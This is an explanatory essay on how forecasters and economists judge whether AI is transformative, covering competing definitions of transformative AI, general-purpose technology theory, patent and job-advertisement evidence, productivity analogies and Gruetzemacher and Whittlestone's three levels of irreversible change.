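# The Transformative Potential of AI: How Forecasters Judge Broad Societal Impact

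## What forecasters mean by a transformative technology

A transformative technology changes how people live and work so widely, or so lastingly, that a society cannot easily return to its earlier ways. Electricity is the standard example. Economists, forecasters and researchers who study the future have tried to turn this loose idea into criteria they can apply while a technology is still spreading. Since 2016, some have applied such criteria to artificial intelligence (AI).

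Their question matters to any government or research funder making plans in 2026, because overestimating or underestimating AI's impact would be expensive. The smartphone changed daily habits and some industries, and governments coped with it largely through existing laws and budgets. Electricity reached almost every industry and household, and a country that lost it now would struggle to keep its hospitals open. The Industrial Revolution, which began in Britain in the mid-18th century, started a rise in output and living standards that has continued since. A planner who expects AI to be another smartphone might revise a few regulations and retrain some staff, while one who expects another Industrial Revolution has to ask where tax revenue would come from if wages stopped supplying most of it.

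This question is mostly about general-purpose AI systems, which can take on many different tasks, including some their developers never planned for. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, could only play Go. In December 2026 the strongest general-purpose systems converse, write software, and work as agents, planning and carrying out a series of steps without a person directing each one. They often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, but their performance is still uneven. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real paid freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that its model Claude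 Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent.

Economists use "general-purpose technology" to mean a technology that people use widely, that keeps improving and that prompts further inventions. A technology becomes one only through years of use. The term is easy to confuse with "general-purpose AI", which describes a system's abilities and so can apply on the day the system is released.

### Forecasting and foresight

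Futures studies, also called futures research, is the systematic study of possible, probable and preferable futures. Much of it grew out of state and military planning after the Second World War, when analysts at organizations such as the RAND Corporation tried to project trends. By the late 1960s, many of them had abandoned the idea of a single predictable future. Olaf Helmer of RAND conceded in 1968 that there were many possible futures and that people could shape them. Researchers in the field have never fully agreed on how much they can predict, and some scientists call it a pseudoscience because claims about the distant future are hard to test.

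Forecasters put probabilities or dates on outcomes. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, for instance, holds monthly surveys of AI scientists, economists, other experts and superforecasters, who have a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. In mid-2025 it asked them how likely AI was to reach each level of the Technological Richter Scale, Nate Silver's scale for the impact of inventions, by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the panel had raised its expectations by the survey of April and May 2026.

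Foresight explores several possible futures without choosing one. A foresight team might describe one future in which present trends collapse, another in which society takes on a new structure, and a third in which it settles into a new balance within the old structure, then ask a ministry how its plans would fare in each. A funder can use probabilities from forecasting to help decide how much to spend on preparing, and scenarios from foresight to help decide what to prepare. Forecasting needs more precise definitions than foresight does. If half a panel takes "AI transforms society" to mean something like the smartphone and the other half something like the steam engine, the average of their probabilities doesn't estimate the likelihood of either.

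### From matching humans to changing society

Researchers used to define the outcome they were forecasting by comparing machines' capabilities with people's. They asked when "human-level AI" or artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. AGI usually meant a machine that could perform any intellectual task a human can. Some researchers also asked about superintelligence, an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in nearly every domain.

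A term defined by what machines can do reveals little about their effect on society. *Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) reports a June 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human does. The median respondent gave a 54 per cent chance that it would exist by 2028. That figure does not indicate whether employers would buy the machines or what would happen to the people who now do the work. In answer to a separate question about whether the result would be good or bad for humanity, 34 per cent expected harm and 26 per cent expected benefit.

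The main objection to capability terms is that a machine could change society while lacking most human abilities. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) make this case to futures researchers in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, adding that the older terms are poorly defined and draw attention to whatever looks most human. The same objection had already motivated the term "transformative AI", which defines AI by the size of its effect on society. Karnofsky (2016) introduced the term in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker that chose its causes partly by how many people they affect and how deeply. Karnofsky wanted the term to include an AI that speeds up science enormously by reading scientific literature, proposing hypotheses and designing experiments, even if it can do little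 else. The term might also cover a leap in surveillance, if machines could interpret masses of data that now need human watchers.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also had a more tactical reason for using a term with a lower threshold. Many researchers then believed that AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution was centuries away or impossible. The lower threshold let researchers discuss large effects without first agreeing about human-level machines, and without leaving out the possibilities between today's applications and superintelligence.

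Progress in AI has since made the term AGI harder to use. When OpenAI released its model o3 in 2025, commentators argued over whether AGI had already arrived. In *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay for their newsletter AI Snake Oil, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor ask why a supposedly momentous event should be so hard to notice. Helen Toner (2026) recommends dropping the word and naming the exact milestone one means, such as the full automation of AI research. She is also sarcastic about "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which looks to her like AGI under a new label. Her criticism is fair when people treat the phrase as an endpoint, but less fair when they use it only to describe a system with many uses.

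### Four early definitions

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone compared four definitions of transformative AI and found all of them somewhat ambiguous. Two were Karnofsky's and Zhang and Dafoe's. The others came from Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018), a research agenda written at Oxford, and Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), a study of military power.

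| Source | Transformative AI is AI that… | Defined by |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | "precipitates a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution" | Impact |
| Dafoe | "could lead to radical changes in welfare, wealth, or power" | Possible impact |
| Horowitz | can do more than a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence | Capability |
| Zhang and Dafoe | has long-term impacts that "may be as profound as the industrial revolution" | Possible impact |

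Against Karnofsky, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone object that nobody knows what "comparable" would mean. They quote only half of what Karnofsky wrote, though. The original text admits that the rough definition leaves a lot to judgement and adds a more detailed one, which an AI system or technology satisfies by meeting any of these conditions:

- **Research:** AI could do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing another technology, and people come to credit that technology as the main driver of a transition as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution.
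- **Work:** AI could do the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide, or earned over half of world wages, unaided and for roughly what human workers cost.
- **Direct effect:** a technology built around AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes the main driver of such a transition.

The work condition is the most useful to a forecaster because somebody could check it without waiting for historians to judge the technology's effects. Fixing the jobs at those of 2016 also stops the target from moving as the labour market changes. But the condition tests only ability and cost, so a company could meet it with a system in a laboratory before offices and factories had changed at all. Karnofsky acknowledged this gap, writing that neither definition strictly implies the other, but that whatever met the detailed one would quite likely meet the rough one. That judgment assumes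 that employers would soon put such a system to work.

Open Philanthropy later published a note explaining that most people who read the rough definition took it to mean something much smaller, perhaps because of talk of a "fourth industrial revolution". The note compares measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. These measures changed far more after the first Industrial Revolution than they did because of the Black Death or the two world wars. The note also distinguishes between when a change becomes all but certain and when people feel it. The effects of the Industrial Revolution may have been more or less guaranteed by 1810, when most of them had yet to happen. A forecast of "transformative AI by 2036" therefore has to specify which of those moments counts.

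Dafoe sets a lower threshold. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone ask what would make a change "radical", and a footnote in Dafoe's agenda partly answers them. It applies the term to effects larger than the ordinary reorganisation of an industry but smaller than those of the agricultural and industrial revolutions, which Dafoe calls "revolutionary". Dafoe chose this middle range so that researchers would join the wider conversation about AI and watch for small beginnings, since the first steam engines did not look revolutionary to most people. Dafoe acknowledges that researchers may lose sight of the largest effects as a result. Five months later, in the note about their research centre at the end of the survey report, Zhang and Dafoe returned to the Industrial Revolution as the threshold. Their use of "long-term" and "may" also makes it almost impossible to show that a technology doesn't meet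 the definition, because they give no date by which a lack of effects would count against it.

Horowitz, who credits the term to a set of slides by Dafoe, uses a different kind of definition. It places AI on a spectrum from AlphaGo to superintelligence and calls the middle "transformative", leaning towards the general end. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone reasonably object that this range covers a great deal. The bigger problem for a planner is that the definition includes no effect on society.

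Whether the AI systems of December 2026 are transformative depends on the definition. They are in Horowitz's sense, because they do far more than one narrow task but still fail at much that people do well. They plausibly are in Dafoe's sense, which depends only on what AI could lead to. They are not yet by Karnofsky's rough definition, because no transition of the size it requires has taken place. To address this ambiguity, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone divided the term into three levels, from lasting change in one domain to change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Some economists prefer to use a threshold rate of economic growth.

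### Capability, use and impact

These disagreements involve three claims that people often conflate: that an AI system can do something, that people use it widely, and that society has changed as a result. Horowitz's account of the aircraft carrier shows how they differ. The British Navy invented the carrier in 1918, so the capability to base aircraft on a ship existed before navies had adopted carriers in any number. The Royal Navy then used its carriers mainly to launch planes that spotted targets for battleships, and naval warfare changed little. The Japanese and American navies later transformed naval warfare by using the carrier as a floating airfield that could strike on its own.

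The same gaps appear with AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides a technology's path into invention, innovation and diffusion (its spread into actual use). Large language models, which learn from text to produce text, are an invention, and a code editor built on one is an innovation. Diffusion starts when individuals use such tools to make simple apps, and continues as people adapt what they do to the tools. Each step needs its own evidence. Narayanan points out that a model's high test score does not show that a product built on the model is useful. Sales of the product would also not show that an economy had become more productive.

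Even careful writers sometimes treat forecasts of AI's abilities as forecasts of its effects on society. Dafoe's agenda reports that AI experts see about a 10 per cent chance within a decade, and 25 per cent within two, of AI capabilities that could radically transform welfare, wealth or power. In a footnote, Dafoe attributes both figures to a survey about when AI would outperform all humans at all tasks. The experts were forecasting ability, and Dafoe inferred the potential effects on wealth and power. Karnofsky made a similar inference more openly. In putting the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10 per cent or more, Karnofsky drew some support from a survey about high-level machine intelligence, arguing that this would mostly be harder to achieve than transformative AI. That argument holds only if machines with such abilities would transform the economy. Newer surveys distinguish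 between these questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), for example, covers AI's future capabilities, adoption and effects as separate subjects.

Forecasters disagree mainly about how tightly the three are linked. Narayanan and Kapoor think the links are loose. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes a long causal chain between a gain in capability and a change in society, with benefits and risks arising when people deploy AI. AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* argues that even a real AGI would not shock the economy, because diffusion takes decades. On this view, a minister who hears that a company has built AGI would have no reason to change policy that day.

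The carrier and Karnofsky's work condition, which a system could meet without anybody hiring it, both support their argument. The argument is weakest where a technology needs very few adopters. A hospital has to retrain staff, rewrite procedures and settle who is liable before an AI system changes how it treats patients, but a laboratory whose AI can do AI research only needs to put it to work on the next model. This is why Toner's example of a specific milestone, fully automated AI research, matters. It could set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better and better AI. Capability could then keep improving for years before most of the economy had absorbed the first version.

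## General-purpose technologies and whether AI is one

A few technologies, such as steam power and electricity, spread into almost every industry and led to new inventions for decades. In 1995, Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg called these "general purpose technologies" and proposed a theory of them in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth"?*. Economists still judge whether AI is one mainly by the paper's three tests: pervasiveness (wide use), continued improvement, and complementary invention (new products and ways of working that would have been pointless without the core technology).

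### How the feedback works

A technology that passes these tests should raise output for longer than one that merely sells well, because its makers and users keep giving each other reasons to invent. A factory owner in 1900, for example, might power every machine by belts from one steam-driven shaft. Giving each machine its own electric motor would mean rebuilding the factory for, say, $100,000 and would save only $80,000 over the building's life, so the owner keeps the shaft. A few years later, better motors raise the saving to $120,000, and rebuilding becomes worthwhile. Other owners rebuild too, and the motor makers now have enough customers to recover the cost of developing a still better motor. That motor then makes it worthwhile to rebuild smaller factories or invent an electric washing machine.

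Real factories went through something like this over several decades. When factories ran on steam, the machines that used the most power had to stand closest to the shaft. Once each machine had its own motor, owners could arrange the machines in the order of production. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, count this rearrangement among the steps that led to Ford's assembly line.

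The chips that run AI have a similar history. Nvidia designed its graphics processors to draw images, and in 2007 it made them easier to program for other calculations. AI became an important use for them, so Nvidia began designing new chips for neural networks in 2016 and for generative AI (systems that produce content such as text, images and code) in 2022. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares two Nvidia processors sold at similar prices in 2007 and 2024. Over that period, the cost of a given amount of computing fell by 24 per cent a year, to less than a fiftieth of its 2007 level. Cheaper computing in turn makes more uses of AI worth trying.

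The cycle can also stall. A motor maker collects only the price of the motor, while the factory owner keeps much of the saving, so the maker has less reason to do research than its customers would like. The factory owner may also put off rebuilding until better motors arrive. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg concluded that such markets tend to produce too little innovation, too late. An AI developer is in the same position as the motor maker when a customer reorganises its business around a model and keeps most of the gains.

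### A longer list of characteristics

In *Economic Transformations* (2005), Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar defined a general-purpose technology more fully, as a single, recognisable technology that starts with much room for improvement, comes into use across the economy, has many different uses and creates many spillovers. Spillovers are effects on people and industries beyond the technology's makers and buyers. They found 24 general-purpose technologies in history, starting with the domestication of plants. In their later paper, Bekar and colleagues expanded the definition into six characteristics, which the table below lists with examples from electricity and the position of AI in December 2026.

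| Characteristic | Electricity | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Develops together with the technologies that support it | Power stations, transmission lines, motors | Chips, data centres, training methods |
| Makes further inventions possible | Computers, household appliances | Coding agents, more capable robots |
| Some of those inventions change economic, political or social life | Mass-produced cars and the suburbs that followed | Programming has changed; wider effects are unclear |
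| Has no close substitute | Nothing else can run a computer | People could still do most of the work, more slowly |
| Has a wide range of applications | Obvious in any power cut | Writing, software, customer service, research |
| Starts crude and improves | Long experimentation before practical use | From 2.5 to 41.3 per cent on the Remote Labor Index in about a year |

AI has most trouble meeting the criterion that a general-purpose technology has no close substitutes. Bekar and colleagues take this to mean that no other technology could do the job, and that the whole system would fail without the technology in question. In 2021, people themselves did most of the work they give AI in 2026, such as writing code or answering customers, and they could do it again. But the three economists apply the criterion less strictly to their own example, the three-masted sailing ship. They accept that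 the inventions it led to were technically possible without it but would not have been profitable. AI does better by that standard because it could make affordable what was already possible, such as a private tutor for every pupil.

The sailing ship had one use, carrying people and goods, but the trade it made possible transformed port cities and encouraged merchants to develop joint-stock companies and marine insurance. To account for such cases, Bekar and colleagues give two definitions of a general-purpose technology. One requires many uses across most of the economy. The other requires only wide use, so it includes the sailing ship, the printing press and the railway. The case for AI doesn't depend on the looser definition, since a single model can both draft a contract and debug a program.

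### Measuring generality with patents

To measure how widely an invention spreads, economists often look at patents. A patent cites the earlier patents it builds on, and patent offices sort patents by field, so a researcher can see which fields took up an idea. Hall, Jaffe and Trajtenberg (2001), in *The NBER Patent Citation Data File*, included an index of generality in their large public database of US patents. The usual formula is:

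generality = 1 − (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Here s₁ is the share of the patent's later citations that come from the first field, s₂ the share from the second, and so on. If every citation comes from one field, that field's share is 1 and the index is 1 − 1² = 0. If the citations come evenly from five fields, each share is 0.2, each square is 0.04, and the index is 1 − (5 × 0.04) = 0.8. Squaring gives large shares more weight, so an uneven spread scores lower. A patent with 80 per cent of its citations from one field and 5 per cent from each of four others is also cited from five fields, but scores only 0.35.

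The score depends heavily on how fields are divided. PatSeer's *Additional Value Indicators*, a help page for a patent-search service, describes an index that uses the fairly narrow classes of the international patent system. A patent cited evenly in five of those classes scores 0.8, but it would score 0 under broader categories if all five classes fell within one of them, such as computing. The number of citations also matters, because a patent with only one always scores 0. The score doesn't work for old patents such as Alexander Graham Bell's 1876 telephone patent, whose first recorded citation dates from 1956 and which had only ten by March 2018.

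Hall and Trajtenberg (2004), in *Uncovering GPTS with Patent Data*, tried to avoid these problems by using several measures at once. For three million US patents granted between 1967 and 1999, they measured each patent's generality, its number of citations and the growth of its class, then did the same for the patents that cited it. The patents that ranked highest were mostly in information technology. This is reassuring about the method, though it was already clear by 2004 that computers were widely used.

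### What patents and job advertisements show about AI

AI patents look general by these measures. The OECD paper *What technologies are at the core of AI?* examined AI patents protected in the United States from 2000 to 2018 and found that "core" AI patents were more general than other patents and drew on a wider range of earlier work. Part of this result may come from how the researchers chose the core patents. They selected them based on how often other AI patents cited them, and a patent with many citations has more chances to receive some from distant fields.

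Whether AI looks like a general-purpose technology also depends on what counts as AI. *AI Technological Trajectories in Patent Data* compares four ways of identifying AI patents and finds that the resulting sets differ in size and growth. The smallest set, chosen with recent AI keywords, comes closest to a general-purpose technology, with the strongest growth and generality. In all four sets, a few firms hold a large part of the inventions. *Is Artificial Intelligence Generating a New Paradigm?* finds that concentration is falling as young and small firms enter, and that AI invention is moving from the computing industry into other services. Both findings can be true, because a few firms can hold a large share of inventions even as that share shrinks.

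*Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?*, written for the OECD by Calvino, Haerle and Liu in June 2025, is the broadest official assessment and applies all three of Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's tests. According to a summary in PPC Land's *Generative AI shows characteristics of general purpose technology*, generative AI patents from 2000 to 2023 were spread unevenly across more than 21 areas of application. Software had 32,780 patents, compared with 5,994 in life and medical sciences, 5,473 in business solutions, and 1,420 in banking and finance.

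To assess complementary invention, Calvino and colleagues looked at citations to generative AI patents from 2010 to 2020. More than 80 per cent of the patents were cited within three years, usually from a wider set of fields than their own. Patents published in 2018 drew citations from 34 fields, including medical technology and transport. This is good evidence of reach, but the count does not show how evenly the citations were spread, and 30 of the 34 fields could have supplied only one or two each. As evidence of continued improvement, they reported that developers had increased the computing used to train AI models 4.4-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024, and that newer models did better on reading, mathematics and reasoning tests.

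They concluded that generative AI has "considerable potential to qualify" as a general-purpose technology and appears to show all three characteristics. That caution was reasonable in 2025. Their evidence of pervasiveness included an estimate, based on the tasks in different jobs, that language models could affect at least a tenth of the work of about 80 per cent of American workers, and at least half the work of 19 per cent. Such estimates describe how AI could affect a job, whether or not employers adopt it.

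Job advertisements are closer to what employers are doing. Baily and colleagues checked which advertisements in a dataset from the data company Lightcast mentioned AI-related terms, using a list that other economists drew up in 2020 and adding newer terms such as "genAI". About 4 per cent of American advertisements did in 2025. Their update, *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026), put the share at 7 per cent in May 2026. In the information sector, which includes much of the software industry, the share had risen from 10 per cent in 2021 to 31 per cent.

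By this measure AI is spreading, but mostly where one would expect. However, the measure tracks demand for AI skills, not use of AI. An accountant can ask a chatbot to explain a tax rule without any skill that an employer would advertise for, just as hardly any job advertisement today asks for experience with electricity. A low share could mean that firms have little use for AI, or that AI has become so easy to use that they don't think to mention it. The early part of the rise, around 2017, also came well before generative AI was of practical use to most businesses.

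### Light bulb, dynamo or microscope

Baily and colleagues, of the Brookings Institution and the US Federal Reserve, compare generative AI with three older inventions. Each had a different effect on productivity, or output per hour of work.

The light bulb made workplaces safer and brighter. Productivity grew faster while firms were installing bulbs, then returned to its old rate of growth once everyone had them. Suppose a better lamp raises output per hour by 5 per cent and takes 20 years to reach every workplace. It adds about a quarter of a percentage point to annual growth over those 20 years. After that, output per hour stays 5 per cent higher than it would have been, but grows at its old rate.

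The dynamo, which turns mechanical energy into electricity, is their example of a general-purpose technology. Factories gained first from replacing belts with wires and motors, and again from the new layouts that motors allowed. Each new use produced its own light-bulb effect, and because new uses kept appearing, the boost to growth lasted longer. They admit in a footnote that the comparison somewhat understates the light bulb's importance, because demand for lighting led to central power stations.

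The compound microscope is an "invention of a method of invention". It lets the same number of scientists discover more. Such a tool may be in only a few thousand laboratories and still affect the whole economy through the medicines or materials developed there. Baily and colleagues sort these inventions by whether they help people observe, analyse, communicate or organise research, so the printing press and the corporate laboratory both count.

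They acknowledge that their evidence for the dynamo comparison is uneven. They are most confident that AI keeps improving. A model that gets better only because its developer spent more on computing doesn't make the economy more productive, so they look for improvement at a given cost. AI does well by this measure, since better algorithms halved the cost of training a model of a given size about every eight months through 2024. This is better evidence than the growth in training computation that Calvino and colleagues reported, which reflects developers using more resources as much as getting better results. Hardware has continued to improve too. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, introduced in 2024, produce roughly four times as much text as the previous generation for similar power.

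The case for complementary invention is a little weaker. Baily and colleagues point to chat interfaces, coding assistants, agents and robots that can interpret camera images. Two of their examples predate ChatGPT, so they are better evidence about AI in general than about generative AI. JPMorgan Chase's contract-reading software, which the bank credited with saving 360,000 hours of work, dates from 2017, and a hospital system's tool for answering Covid questions dates from 2020. The coding agents of 2026 are stronger evidence, because programmers now hand them whole tasks that earlier tools could only assist with.

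Wide adoption remains the hardest test to argue that AI has met, as it was in 2025. The US Census Bureau found that about 17 per cent of American firms were using AI in March 2026, far short of electricity's reach. Baily and colleagues called the overall case "compelling" in 2025, but in 2026 they wrote of "suggestive evidence". They still expected a noteworthy rise in productivity, perhaps spread over decades as it was with computers.

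For the microscope comparison, they show that AI can help at each stage of research. It can fill in missing parts of a telescope image, detect attitudes in huge collections of text, simulate a physical system that a laboratory would otherwise have to build, and draft a grant application. They also find that scientists use it heavily. People in life, physical and social science jobs made up 0.9 per cent of American employment but accounted for 6.4 per cent of requests to Anthropic's model Claude. But only 0.9 per cent of all requests concerned tasks close to scientific discovery, such as building a mathematical model of a phenomenon. From 2023, about 60 public companies a quarter mentioned AI in connection with research when they presented their earnings to investors, though they may have done so only because investors liked to hear about it.

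None of this shows that research had become faster. Early versions of the 2025 paper cited a study in which AI seemed to speed up discovery in materials science. Baily and colleagues dropped the study after its author's university and leading researchers questioned it, and remarked that credible evidence on the point would be timely.

### Invention in mathematics

Mathematics provided some of that evidence in 2026. In October, an internal Anthropic model produced a proof that refuted two assumptions on which theoretical computer scientists had built many other results. One concerned the 3SUM problem, in which a program must find three numbers in a list that add up to zero. Researchers had assumed that the number of steps must grow roughly as the square of the list's length. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (October 2026), by Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams,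 simplifies and strengthens the proof, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992. In November, AI was also used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

Only months before these results, Baily and colleagues thought it an open question whether generative AI could grasp the underlying structure of a subject or was only applying a "bag of heuristics", a collection of rules of thumb that happen to work. The second view now looks wrong, at least in mathematics, because it is hard to see how AI could use surface patterns alone to solve problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades.

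A microscope changes science when ordinary scientists use it, though, and a few spectacular proofs could have come from a few expensive experiments. How widely mathematicians use AI may therefore be more telling. Quanta Magazine reported in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026) that about half of new mathematics papers disclosed a contribution from AI. That is very fast uptake for a research tool, but it doesn't show how much of the mathematics AI supplied in each paper, or whether mathematicians were making discoveries any faster than before.

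The value of these proofs as inventions is also debatable. For a list of a billion numbers, the new 3SUM exponent would reduce the number of steps by less than 2 per cent, ignoring overheads. The result matters because it overturns a belief about what is possible. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners accepted that AI could solve major problems but argued that solving them had only ever been a proxy for understanding. If they are right, correct proofs that nobody has absorbed may do little to help people make further discoveries.

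Mathematics is also an unusually easy field for AI to do research in. A mathematician or a computer can check a proof without building anything, while a chemist has to make and test a promising molecule, and a drug company then has to run trials. The evidence from 2026 is enough to call AI an invention of a method of invention in mathematics, but the case for laboratory science still rests mostly on predictions.

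### Is the concept any use?

Some historians doubt that general-purpose technologies are a real category. The economic historian Alexander Field argued in 2011 that a technology's generality is often a poor guide to its importance. The cotton gin, which separates cotton fibre from seeds, had one purpose but enormous consequences, while the felt-tipped pen has many purposes and has changed very little. Field also questioned whether steam, electricity and computing had enough in common for lessons from one to apply to the others. He complained that economists wrongly treated the dynamo, rather than the steam turbine, as the breakthrough in electric power.

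Economists also disagree about how many general-purpose technologies there have been. Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar listed 24, while Bresnahan and Trajtenberg thought that each era had "a handful". Others recognise only two or three since the Industrial Revolution. *General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2005) concentrates on electricity and information technology as perhaps the two most important so far. Vernon Ruttan's list of six included nuclear energy, which isn't among the 24. Calling AI a general-purpose technology could therefore mean that it is comparable to electricity, or to lean production, a method of running factories with little waste that is among the 24.

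Bekar and colleagues reply that many useful categories have blurred edges. Economists still talk about monopolies and competitive markets, although real industries shade from one into the other. The felt-tipped pen doesn't meet their definition because it has close substitutes. They consider the cotton gin consistent with the theory, which allows single-purpose inventions to have large effects. They agree that people put too much weight on one machine, the dynamo. They count the whole developing body of knowledge about generating and distributing electricity as the general-purpose technology, and the steam turbine as a separate technology that complemented it.

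This is a good answer to the complaint about unclear boundaries, but it mostly doesn't solve the problem of hindsight. They say the electronic computer was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one in 1990, and that people can argue about when it changed. They also say that computers and the internet surprised everyone, while hydrogen fuel cells seemed to have the potential but never became efficient enough. Their 2005 list included nanotechnology, which had not yet spread through the economy as the computer had. A forecaster in 2026 can say that AI improves quickly and has many uses, but can't yet confirm that it will be widely used across the economy.

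The defenders are most persuasive when they refuse to define these technologies by their effect on the economy. Jovanovic and Rousseau do define them that way, as new methods of producing and inventing with a "protracted aggregate impact". But if a technology has to transform the economy to count as general-purpose, then the prediction that general-purpose technologies will transform economies is true by definition. Bekar and colleagues judge a technology by its characteristics and treat its effects as a separate question. By their definition the laser qualifies, because shops, hospitals and observatories all use it and many inventions depend on it, even though it fitted into the existing economy without causing great upheaval. If AI turns out to fit into existing offices and hospitals as easily, it could meet all of these criteria and still change society little.

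## Irreversibility, breadth and extremity: three levels of transformative AI

A general-purpose technology can fit into society with little upheaval, as the laser did, while a technology with one main use can permanently change international politics, as nuclear weapons did. Forecasters therefore need a way to describe the size of the change itself. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone proposed one in a 2019 preprint, and *Futures* published the final version in 2022.

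"The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence" defines transformative AI mainly by practically irreversible change. It takes this criterion from technologies that most people would call transformative, such as steam power, electricity and nuclear weapons, because nobody could go back after them. Great powers could not plan their wars after Hiroshima as they had before it, and it is hard to imagine any society giving up electricity. A change is practically irreversible if no motivated group could undo it with the will, knowledge and resources available to it. A country could physically dismantle its power grid, for example, but no government could find the support to do it.

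Irreversible changes vary widely, so the next step was to separate them by breadth, which is how many parts of life a change reaches, and extremity, which is how large the change is for its time. For example, a doubling of income per person over a century would have astonished people in 1700 but would be a poor result today.

From these ideas they built three levels. Each covers any AI technology or application with the potential to cause a certain kind of change.

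| Level | Change it could cause | Historical analogue | Their AI examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative AI | "practically irreversible change focused primarily in a specific domain or sector of society" | Nuclear weapons' effect on warfare and international security | Facial recognition for surveillance, drone swarms |
| Transformative AI | Practically irreversible change "broad enough to impact most important aspects of life and society" | Electricity, the internal combustion engine | Learning algorithms in use across most of society |
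| Radically transformative AI | The same, but also "extreme enough to result in changes in key metrics" of human progress and well-being | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Systems that can do essentially all economically relevant tasks |

The main sign of the middle level would be a rise in productivity across the economy. Signs of the top level would be changes in measures such as physical health, income and self-reported well-being. One draft of the paper had only the upper two levels. Adding the lowest level made room for nuclear weapons, which few economists count as a general-purpose technology.

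Karnofsky used "transformative AI" to mean roughly what Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call *radically* transformative AI. A forecast of "transformative AI by 2036" is therefore a much bolder claim in his sense than in theirs.

### Lock-in and the QWERTY keyboard

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use "lock-in" as another word for irreversibility. Economists usually use the term more specifically, for an early choice that becomes too costly to change because so many later choices depend on it. Their usual example is the QWERTY keyboard, which dates from the 1870s. In 1985, the economic historian Paul David argued that it survived because typists learned the layout that most offices had, and offices bought the machines that most typists could use. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936 and promised much faster typing, but hardly anyone switched.

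Suppose that learning a better keyboard layout takes a typist 50 hours and then saves 20 hours a year. A typist who switches alone also spends, say, 30 hours a year adjusting to colleagues' machines, and so loses 10 hours a year overall and never recovers the training time. No typist would therefore switch alone, even though everyone would recover the 50 hours in two and a half years, and save time after that, if the whole office switched together.

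Anyone can now change a laptop's keyboard layout in its settings without affecting anybody else, but most people still use QWERTY. Habit explains some of this. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis also suggested in 1990 that the evidence for Dvorak's layout was poor and that people had little to gain by switching. If so, QWERTY may have lasted partly because nobody was motivated enough to replace it.

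The QWERTY keyboard is an awkward case for the framework because it seems thoroughly locked in yet hardly matters. Read literally, the definition of narrowly transformative technology would include it, as long as typing counts as a domain. The best reply is that Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone want irreversible change in the "trajectories of human life and progress". The typewriter changed office work, but it would have done so with the letters in almost any order. They also write of "important" domains when they introduce narrow transformation, although the formal definition omits the word. These points are enough to exclude QWERTY, but they make irreversibility a less decisive test than Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone imply. A forecaster also has to judge whether the change is important, and the framework gives little help with that at the lowest level.

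Whether a change is practically irreversible also depends on the tools people have at the time. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone point out that radically transformative AI might reverse inequalities that colonialism left behind and that long seemed permanent, though it might also strengthen them.

### Nuclear weapons, electricity and the pill

South Africa dismantled its six nuclear bombs around 1990, and the United States and Russia have scrapped most of the warheads they had in the 1980s. But countries can't easily give up the knowledge of how to build these weapons, so a country that disarms still has to plan for a rival that might secretly rearm.

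In 1995, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that even this knowledge could fade, because much of it was skill that weapon designers learned by working together and that blueprints alone would not preserve. In the 2000s, the United States needed more of a secret warhead material called Fogbank and found that it had forgotten how to make it, but its engineers worked out the process again after several years. Countries would still have to plan for a rival that could rebuild a bomb in a few years, so nuclear weapons pass the test of irreversibility. Their limited breadth puts them at the lowest level, because they changed war and diplomacy far more than they changed how people farm, shop or raise children.

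Electricity belongs at the middle level because its effects were broad, unlike those of nuclear weapons. They were not extreme enough for the top level. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone argue that electricity alone did not shift long-run measures of human progress as the Industrial Revolution did.

The contraceptive pill is harder to classify. It does one thing, so it fails any test that requires many uses, but it affected marriage, education and work. The economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz found in 2002 that once young, unmarried American women could legally get the pill, they married later and more of them entered professions such as law and medicine.

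The pill's level depends on what "most important aspects of life" means. If it means a majority of the important aspects, the pill probably falls short, since it did little to transport or the food supply. If it means the aspects that matter most, family and work are surely among them, and the pill belongs at the same level as electricity. On both readings, the breadth of the pill's effects decides its level, and counting its uses instead would give the wrong answer.

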